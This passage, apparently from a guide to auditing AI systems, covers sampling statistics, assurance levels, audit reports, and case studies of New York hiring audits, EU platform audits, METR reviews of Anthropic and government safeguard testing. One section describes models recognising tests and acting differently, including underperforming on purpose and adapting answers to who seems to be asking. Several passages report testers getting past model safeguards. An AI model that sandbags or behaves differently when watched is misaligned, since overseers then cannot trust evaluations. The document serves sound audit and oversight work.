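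An adverse inference is fair when the provider refuses to share a specific record that its claim depends on. If the provider says a second engineer approves every change but won't show the approvals, the auditor can reasonably treat them as missing. The inference would be unfair if the auditor had asked for every employee's email, which the provider could refuse for privacy reasons. In that case the auditor should make a narrower request, and if that also fails, lower the level of assurance or leave the question out of the conclusion.

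## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

An auditor plans the work around the claims most likely to be wrong, then checks the provider's controls, tests the system, interviews staff and resolves any contradictions. The provider may correct facts in the draft report but should not influence its conclusions. Afterwards, someone must check that the provider made the agreed repairs and that the conclusion still holds as the system changes.

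AI auditors have no agreed procedure of their own, but they can borrow from two sets of rules. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of the international standard for auditing things other than financial accounts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs audits of very large online platforms, including their algorithms.

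### Planning from the main risks

The European Commission requires auditors to analyse three kinds of risk before carrying out any checks, and to update the analysis as evidence comes in. Inherent risk comes from what the system does and where people use it. Control risk is the chance that the provider's controls will miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor will miss it too.

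In the invented audit of the claims assistant, long policies have a high inherent risk because the assistant missed exclusions in 9 of the firm's 60 test cases. The main control is a claims handler who reads the cited policy page, but a busy handler may skip this check. The detection risk would be high if the auditor tested mostly short policies. The auditor should therefore spend much of the budget on long policies and very little on tasks such as confirming the assistant's release date.

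Under the EU rules, the final report must describe the original test plan and any later changes to it, so readers can see whether the auditor dropped a test during the audit.

### Checking the design of a control

A control can fail because its design is unworkable or because people ignore it. The auditor checks the design first, since there is little point in sampling the records of an unworkable control.

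Suppose the software firm requires a second engineer to approve every release. The auditor would ask whether an engineer can approve their own work from a second account, whether the approver sees the test results, and whether the software blocks an unapproved release or only records it. The international standard has two levels of assurance, and the higher one requires the auditor to do more than ask staff whether a control exists. For example, the auditor could watch an engineer try to publish an unapproved release in a test environment.

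### Sampling 59 releases

The next step is to find out whether people followed the control throughout the period. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, gives several rules that carry over well to AI:

- Every item should have a chance of selection, ideally across the whole period.
- The list must be complete. An auditor who samples recorded releases cannot discover unrecorded ones, so the auditor should compare the firm's list with the servers' logs of what actually ran.
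- If the record for a selected item is missing, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a failure.

Under the standard, auditors checking account balances should also examine every item too important to leave to sampling, and that makes sense here too. Suppose the firm published 1,000 releases of its claims software for all its customers during the period. Forty of them changed the filter, so the auditor checks all forty. Most of the other 960 were small fixes. The auditor picks 59 of those 960 at random and finds the second engineer's sign-off on every one.

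If 5% of releases lacked a sign-off, each release picked would have a 95% chance of having one. The chance that all 59 had one would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the 960 releases lack a sign-off. The PCAOB gives almost the same example, with no failures in 60 items.

The 95% figure is valid only if the auditor chose the 59 releases at random from a complete list and the sign-offs are genuine. It would be meaningless if the firm chose the releases. Even a proper sample can easily miss rare failures. If 3 of the 960 releases lacked a sign-off, the sample would include at least one of them only about one time in six.

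A single missing sign-off would raise the upper limit from about 5% to 7.8%. Extending the sample only after such a result gives the firm a second chance to pass. If the auditor checked another 34 releases and found no more failures, one failure in 93 would bring the limit back just under 5%. With this second chance, a firm with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%. If the auditor wants the option of a larger sample, the plan should include it from the start and allow for the higher chance of passing.

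### Testing 300 claims

The auditor can learn from records how people worked, but also has to test the assistant itself. Suppose the firm promises in its contract that the assistant will make a serious error on fewer than 1% of claims on policies of up to 60 pages. The parties define a serious error as a draft that would cost someone more than $5,000 if staff followed it. The auditor picks 300 claims on policies of that length at random from the insurer's files, and senior adjusters decide each one without seeing the assistant's draft. The assistant makes a serious error in 2 of the 300.

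The observed rate is 0.7%, which looks like a pass. But the auditor needs to know how high the true rate could be. The usual answer is the rate, *p*, at which a sample of 300 would contain two errors or fewer only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 + 300*p*(1 − *p*)^299 + 44,850*p*²(1 − *p*)^298 = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of finding no errors, one error and two errors. The solution, about 2.1%, is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate. The auditor therefore can't confirm the promise of "below 1%", but hasn't disproved it either, because the true rate could be well under 1%.

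A larger test might settle the question. If the auditor had found no errors, 299 claims would have been just enough to show that the error rate was below 1%. With two errors, the auditor would have needed 628. If the assistant kept making 2 serious errors per 300 claims, the auditor would need about 2,500 claims. Before promising such a low rate, a firm should work out how large a test it would take to prove it.

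This calculation also depends on the cases being representative. It applies to short policies, to the version the auditor tested, and to claims like those in the insurer's files. It would be a poor guide to performance after a hurricane that produced thousands of unusual claims in a week. It also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so the auditor should report tests of those separately.

### Interviews and contradictory evidence

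Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily". He thinks an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. Interviews are most useful when the auditor asks about particular events, such as by asking staff to show the last release they rejected instead of asking whether they review releases carefully.

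Suppose a former engineer tells the auditor that on busy days approvers signed off releases without reading them. This conflicts with the perfect result from the 59 releases. The auditor goes back to the timestamps and finds that in 12 cases the second engineer approved the release within ten seconds of receiving it. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an earlier meeting about the changes, so the auditor looks for notes or comments from before the approvals. If there are none, the auditor should report that all 59 releases had a sign-off but that 12 showed no sign of a review.

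The Malaysian Institute of Accountants requires auditors to consider evidence that contradicts a claim as well as evidence that supports it, and to record how they dealt with anything inconsistent with their final conclusion. Without these rules, an auditor under time pressure could rely on a sample that supports the claim and ignore an interview that contradicts it.

Near the end of the audit, the auditor asks the provider for a signed statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows about. The statement is weak evidence, since a dishonest provider could sign it, but it makes a named person answerable for any concealment. If the provider refuses to sign, the auditor has to reconsider how far to trust the provider's other statements.

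### What the provider may correct

Providers should see the draft report, because auditors make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let the provider correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The auditor would record the responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final report.

Suppose the auditor's draft lists 37 missed exclusions in 300 claims on long policies. The firm shows that a later amendment had cancelled the exclusion in three cases, so the auditor changes the number to 34. The firm then asks the auditor to replace "exceeded the limit" with "showed room for improvement". The auditor should refuse, because 34 misses in 300 is 11%, more than twice the agreed limit of 5%. The firm can state its objection in the report.

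AI companies have sought more control than this. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarised a Reuters investigation into the two companies' negotiations with outside evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies with the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would be able to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Most of the difficulty comes from the word "proprietary",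 which could cover almost any embarrassing detail about a product. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes to arbitration and having the auditor attest that any published summary is fair.

### Choosing the conclusion

Auditors in other fields use four kinds of conclusion. A clean (or unmodified) conclusion means that the auditor had enough evidence and found no material problem. The choice among the other three depends on what went wrong and how much of the subject it affects.

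| | The effect is material but limited | The effect is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a failure | Qualified: the provider met the criteria "except for" the failure | Adverse: the provider did not meet the criteria |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified: the provider met the criteria "except for" possible effects of the gap | Unable to conclude, also called a disclaimer |

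The failure on long policies would lead to a qualified conclusion if most of the insurer's policies were short, but the same error rate would justify an adverse conclusion if most were long. If the firm had also withheld its release records, incident file and test claims, the auditor should decline to give a conclusion. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), from the IAASB, the board that writes international auditing standards, has sample wording for all four kinds of conclusion, which an AI auditor could adapt.

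An auditor can also give a separate conclusion on each criterion, which usually helps the reader more than one overall verdict. In EU platform audits, each conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative makes the overall opinion negative. This rule prevents a platform from hiding one serious failure behind dozens of passes, but it also makes one small breach look much like widespread failure unless people read the details. The audit report on YouTube that Google (2024) published labels partial compliance "negative – except for".

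When evidence is missing, EU auditors must explain why they couldn't reach a conclusion. X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) left out every obligation for which the auditor had too little evidence to give any assurance. The auditor stated this near the front, where a regulator would see it. If an auditor drops such obligations without saying so, the reader may assume the provider passed.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

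The wording of a conclusion also depends on the level of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor makes a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the firm followed its approval procedure". With limited assurance, the auditor says only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the firm had not followed it.

An auditor giving limited assurance usually asks staff more questions and tests fewer records than one giving reasonable assurance. For the approval rule, the auditor might interview the head of engineering and look at ten releases. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might check the 59 releases, the timestamps and the servers' logs. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, because the auditor relies on samples and judgement.

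Readers can easily mistake "nothing came to our attention" for a finding that nothing is wrong. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Limited assurance still requires sound criteria. A test that leaves out long policies, for example, is equally unsuitable at either level.

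### A sound summary and a misleading one

Many readers will see only the summary, so it needs to cover the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the main gaps. The auditor of the claims assistant might write:

> We examined Assistant 3.2 as the insurer used it for home claims of up to $50,000 from 4 November 2026 to 30 April 2027. We conclude with reasonable assurance that the software firm and the insurer met the agreed criteria, with three exceptions. On policies over 60 pages, the assistant missed an exclusion in 34 of 300 claims (11%), against a limit of 5%. All 59 releases we sampled had a second engineer's approval, but we found no sign that anyone had reviewed 12 of them. We could not confirm the promise that the assistant seriously mishandles fewer than 1% of claims on shorter policies, because we found 2 serious errors in 300 claims and the true rate could be as high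 as 2.1%. We did not test the developer's model separately and relied on the developer's statements about it without checking them. This conclusion lapses on 31 October 2027, or earlier if the firm changes the model, instructions or filter.

The firm's marketing department might prefer this:

> An independent auditor examined six months of Assistant 3.2's work. The assistant handled more than 99% of test claims on standard-length policies without a serious error, and every release in the auditor's sample had the required approval. The auditor found no evidence that the underlying model is unsafe.

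Every sentence in the second version is true, but it leaves out the failure on long policies and the twelve hasty approvals, and presents an unproven error rate as an achievement. The auditor never tested the model separately, so it found no evidence that the model is unsafe. A contract that lets the firm quote the report only in full, or in a summary the auditor has approved, would prevent such selective reporting.

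### Checking the repairs

Under the EU rules, the auditor must give recommendations and a time frame for each obligation that did not get a plain "positive". The platform then responds in an implementation report, for which the European Commission provides a template. A private audit could use the same arrangement, with a named person responsible for each fix.

The auditor should retest the assistant on new claims, because the firm has seen the 34 long policies that the assistant got wrong and could fix those without solving the general problem. Eight or fewer misses in a fresh random sample of 300 would establish that the miss rate is below 5%.

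It takes longer to confirm that people have changed their habits. If the firm promises more careful approvals, the auditor needs to wait perhaps three months and then sample again. The insurer should also review past decisions and reopen refusals that involved the same kind of error. Missed exclusions usually cost the insurer money, but policyholders bear the loss when their claims are wrongly refused, and repairing the software doesn't reimburse them.

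### When tests do not resemble use

AI tests can be misleading even when the sample is large. For example, the auditor might test clean digital documents when customers send crooked photographs of old policies. The auditor should therefore use realistic inputs, and should also confirm that the version being tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting distinctive data in the test set so that the auditor can later check whether a new model has learned it.

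A model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might behave well because it is being examined, underperform to appear less dangerous, or act recklessly because it concludes that nothing in the test is real.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Frontier models did well above chance, and the newest model from each of the three leading developers in the study did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

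Some evidence suggests that models adapt to their audience. Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, that kept the tasks the same but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to employees of an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect the change.

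This undermines the calculations for the 300 claims, which assume that the assistant treats test claims like any others. The auditor can reduce the problem by using real claims in their usual format, mixing them into normal work, and preventing the drafts from reaching customers. The auditor can also compare the test results with logs of ordinary use. An auditor could use the software released by Li and colleagues to find out how easily models recognise a particular test.

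Chiodo recommends sampling a model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need both samples of ordinary use and deliberate tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This problem is probably minor for flood claims, where a test can look exactly like ordinary work. It is much more serious for tests of whether a frontier model would help with a weapon or sabotage its overseers, because those situations are rare in ordinary use and often look staged. A good result on these tests is weaker evidence than it appears, and the auditor should say so in the report.

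### Re-audits and continuous monitoring

The auditor must consider events up to the date of the report but has no duty under the international standard to check anything afterwards. A customer who wants later checks has to arrange them in advance by listing the events that trigger a partial re-audit, such as a change of model. The firm should tell the auditor about planned changes so that the new tests can start before the release.

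Automatic monitoring can catch unannounced changes. Each night, software could compare the model's digital fingerprint with the approved one and list any new settings. If the developer won't share a fingerprint, the software can look for changes in the answers. Suppose it gives the assistant 100 randomly chosen past claims each night and raises an alarm if the assistant misses four or more exclusions. With a normal miss rate of 1%, a false alarm would occur about once every eight weeks. If the rate rose to 5%, the alarm would sound on about three nights out of four.

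An alarm should suspend the audit's conclusion until someone has reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues also propose a public tracker listing each company's auditor, policies and latest conclusions, which would help customers who might otherwise rely on an old certificate. But monitoring software detects only what it was designed to measure. If the firm's engineers went back to approving releases in ten seconds, the software would probably miss it unless the auditor had set it to check the timestamps.

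Amodei's proposal would use people as monitors. Evaluators inside a company could see decisions as they happen, including those about models that only employees use, but they might become too friendly with the people they assess. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Companies could reduce this danger by rotating the evaluators and having someone outside the company review their work.

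### Whether auditors can keep pace

Auditors can keep pace in some parts of the work by automating repeated tests, and their findings about how a developer approves launches may stay useful after the developer replaces the model they tested.

Keeping pace with new abilities and new ways to fail is harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Few auditors could assemble such a team for a frontier developer. The timetable under the White House Accord is also tight. Stan reports that the six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so some auditors may start work before they have the standards.

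The hypothetical software firm could avoid part of the problem by releasing a new version only after it has passed the agreed tests. A frontier developer could do the same, but it might lose customers with each week's delay, and competitors that skipped the tests would benefit. Without a rule that applies to all developers, auditors of frontier models will often be reporting on the previous version.

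## What audits of AI have found and changed so far

Auditors have found many faults in AI systems and in what companies say about them, but hardly anyone has measured whether people were better off afterwards. The fullest records come from a New York City law on hiring software, the EU's yearly audits of large online platforms, and outside reviews of frontier developers. Most of the reviews of frontier developers are not audits in the strict sense, because the reviewers tested models or weighed a company's arguments without judging the company against criteria set in advance.

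### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

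The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Auditors repeat the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city set no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

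Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports, several of them duplicates, and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that rejects everybody who scores below 60 on a piece of screening software needs an audit, but one that gives the same software's score the same weight as an interview does not. Outsiders can't see which way an employer uses the score.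 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected did, so the published reports probably overrepresent tools that scored well.

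The results look less favorable in a later, larger collection. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it in the 53%, so the figure doesn't mean the tools had become more biased.

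Missing data also makes the good results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 20 applicants do not state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45 of 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women who advanced, the women's rate would exceed the men's. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that gave the necessary numbers and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

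The auditors also had poor access. Most employers lease their software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can examine the vendor's model or training data. Cen and Alur note that the city left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may pool data from several employers, so a report on one employer's website may contain little or no data about that employer's applicants. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in some of those the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results don't measure how the tool treats real people.

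Enforcement was weak too. The city waited for complaints, but applicants seldom know that software has screened them, let alone whether the law covers it. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the department had found one problem. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, and the city has promised to adopt most of his recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

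The law has changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether that made its hiring fairer, since human recruiters can also discriminate, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

### Large online platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors examine how platforms handle illegal content, advertising and complaints, and how their recommendation algorithms choose what people see. The European Commission requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels.

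*From regulation to reality*, published in Compact, a magazine from the accountancy firm KPMG in the Netherlands, reports that 18 of the 19 platforms audited in 2024 received negative overall opinions, with Wikipedia the exception. In the second year, 19 of 23 platforms received negative opinions (Compact, 2026).

The results for individual obligations look much better than the overall opinions. KPMG (2026) found that auditors gave negative conclusions on 11% of obligations in the first year and 6% in the second, while fully positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%. The overall opinions look worse because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would fail at least one about 84% of the time. At 11%, it would do so about 97% of the time. The number of failed obligations is therefore a better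 measure of whether a platform is improving than the overall opinion.

The fall from 11% to 6% is the main published sign that platforms changed something. Platforms have to respond to each recommendation in their own report, and some presumably fixed what the auditors had criticised. But the group of platforms grew between the two years, and a platform can sometimes turn a negative opinion into a positive one by rewriting a document. KPMG reports that many platforms still struggled with terms and conditions, systems for reporting illegal content and transparency reports, and that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties.

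Critics think the audits were weakest on the most important duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as harm to elections or to children. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) finds that most first-year opinions on these duties were positive and that only X received any negative ones. The auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented a process, linked each risk to a countermeasure and kept its paperwork in order. They seldom checked whether the countermeasures worked. In four cases they declined to give an opinion because the European Commission was already investigating the platform, so the public got no audit conclusion where officials had the most serious doubts.

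The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that auditors left unjustified gaps and seemed reluctant to interpret the law, and that platforms defined some of the benchmarks themselves. An auditor who won't interpret a vague duty has to rely on the company's interpretation, which makes it much easier for the company to pass. Solarova and Pecher (2026) compared audits of the rules on profiling children, on explaining recommendations and on targeting advertisements with sensitive data. They found inconsistent methods and too little technical depth, and recommend using software that poses as users and records what the algorithm shows it. Auditors could use this method to check whether an account registered to a 14-year-old receives personalised advertisements, which they can't establish from policy documents.

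Audits contributed little to the first large penalty under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, after an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before any auditor had reported.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly and voluntarily given METR, a non-profit evaluator, confidential material to examine its claims about risk. An early example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions.

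In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and said the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. Ordinary readers could hardly have found the miscounted answer, though they could have criticised the survey's design.

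METR's access and freedom to publish varied widely over the following months. For a September evaluation, METR (2026) could test the model Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto that review or redact any part of it, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

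In the deepest review, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of more AI. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix new dangers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It took no fee but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to try them.

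Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main estimate from benchmarks alone was 1.9 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the conclusion depended heavily on the rest of the evidence.

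METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below 2, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

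Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2, and the gap between that and the estimate of 1.97 is trivial next to the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was defensible as a best estimate, but it left out a doubt that the company had put in writing for a smaller audience.

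METR was able to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but still have to rely on METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

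Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every competitor would want a detailed account of how a developer doubled its speed. But a second evaluator could check METR's reading without publication by examining the same evidence in confidence, or officials could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

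The review may have influenced what Anthropic told investors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in the week METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, because Anthropic was following the same figures itself.

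### Other developers and government testers

METR has done similar but usually narrower work elsewhere. It says it has piloted risk assessments with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it has investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. METR (2025) describes a pre-release risk assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text of METR's earlier report on GPT-5. These reviews are hard for outside readers to compare because the companies shared different things and kept different powers over publication.

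The British and American government institutes test models under voluntary agreements, and some of their findings have led to quick repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the US institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that month that the institutes had found a way past one of its safeguards that worked on almost any topic, and that it had redesigned the safeguard instead of patching the single weakness.

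A finding doesn't necessarily delay a release. In November 2024 the two institutes published their tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released the month before. The institutes had no power to stop the launch. The American testers used publicly known methods and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes cautioned that other companies' models had the same weakness.

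Britain's institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Developers learned from the institute's attacks but were also doing their own research, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute's testing.

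### The cases compared

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Selection rates by race and sex | Compliance with a long list of legal duties | Speed of AI development and the company's account of it | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of particular models |
| Who pays | The employer, or often the software vendor | The platform | METR, apart from free use of models | Taxpayers |
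| Access | Mostly records of scores and selections | Documents, staff, systems and some tests | Internal data and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's website, if the employer thinks the law applies | A full report with redactions | Conclusions, with most of the best evidence redacted | Some reports; often only the developer's account |
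| Consequence of a bad finding | None under the law itself | The platform must respond, and the Commission can investigate | No formal consequence | Voluntary repairs |

Better access did not lead to fuller publication. METR saw very sensitive material but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. The New York auditors saw far less and answered a narrower question, yet employers only have to publish a summary of their work, and the auditors said some clients withheld even that. Of the four arrangements, the EU's has the strongest consequences, because a platform can't simply ignore a negative conclusion. It would be stronger if the auditors tested recommendation algorithms as thoroughly as they check paperwork.

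### Finding faults and reducing harm

All four cases offer evidence that outsiders find faults that companies missed or played down, but there is much less evidence that their work reduces harm. In New York, researchers can't tell whether discrimination has risen or fallen because they don't know which employers use the tools. Fewer negative audit conclusions about European platforms would benefit users only if the platforms had changed what people see and not just their documents. The repaired flaws in ChatGPT Agent come closest to showing reduced harm, since attackers can no longer use them, but nobody knows whether any attacker would have found them.

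To measure an audit's effect, researchers need results from before and after it and a comparison group that nobody audited. The pollution experiment in Gujarat had such a group. The nearest equivalent for AI began in 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The companies had not requested the test. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated it. On darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen from 21% to 2%, IBM's from 35% to 17%, and that of the Chinese company Face++ from 35% to 4%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not examined, had error rates of 31% and 23%.

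That is fairly strong evidence that public criticism made three products more accurate, but it isn't conclusive. The companies knew which photographs the researchers would use, and the comparison group contained only two companies. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone suffered fewer wrongful searches or refusals as a result.

A legislature could build a better test into the next audit law. New York, for example, could have required a randomly chosen half of the covered employers to start a year early, and every covered employer to report selection rates to the city from the beginning. After a year, officials could have compared the two groups to see whether the audits worked. The early employers would have objected to bearing the cost first, but most laws with a phased start treat someone unequally.

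### Audit-washing

The clearest examples of audit-washing, the use of a weak audit as proof of safety or fairness, come from New York. One vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group or say how many had missing data. Another report used only test data and marked every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

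Auditors do criticise the companies that pay them. In the first year, eighteen of nineteen European platforms received a negative opinion and had to publish it. This defence of audits is stronger for specific duties, such as answering complaints about illegal content, than for systemic risk. Most platforms passed on systemic risk on the basis of their paperwork, and could present the result as proof that their algorithms were safe.

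Another reply is that a published weak audit gives critics something to examine. Gerchick and colleagues could expose missing data and invented scores only because the law had forced some employers to publish. Without the law, vendors would probably still have claimed to be free of bias, but with no figures. However, some employers overwrote the previous year's report with the new one, and collecting the reports took six researchers hundreds of hours, which an applicant who reads "audited for bias" on a careers page will not spend.

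Supporters also argue that early audits are bound to be crude and will improve with practice. The record is mixed. Negative conclusions in Europe nearly halved in a year, and METR called the access Anthropic gave it for the late 2026 review "unprecedented", as quoted by Mowshowitz. In New York, though, Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and most of the successors used the same auditor and type of data. Audits seem to improve with practice when someone with authority reads the results and asks for more.

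Several of the remedies are cheap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place, and that old reports stay available in a format that software can read. Each report should also name the tool's version and the period its data covers. Legislators could also forbid companies to advertise that they passed an audit unless it applied a standard they could have failed. Under that rule, no employer in New York could make the claim today, because the law sets no failing score.

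## Writing disclosure and audit rights into contracts

A contract can give a buyer much of what the law does not, including documents about the system, notice of changes and incidents, the right to audit the supplier, and the right to end the contract. The buyer should negotiate these rights before signing, because the supplier has little reason to add them afterwards. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the hypothetical insurer's contract with the software firm places no duty on the developer whose model the firm uses.

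### Questions before the tender

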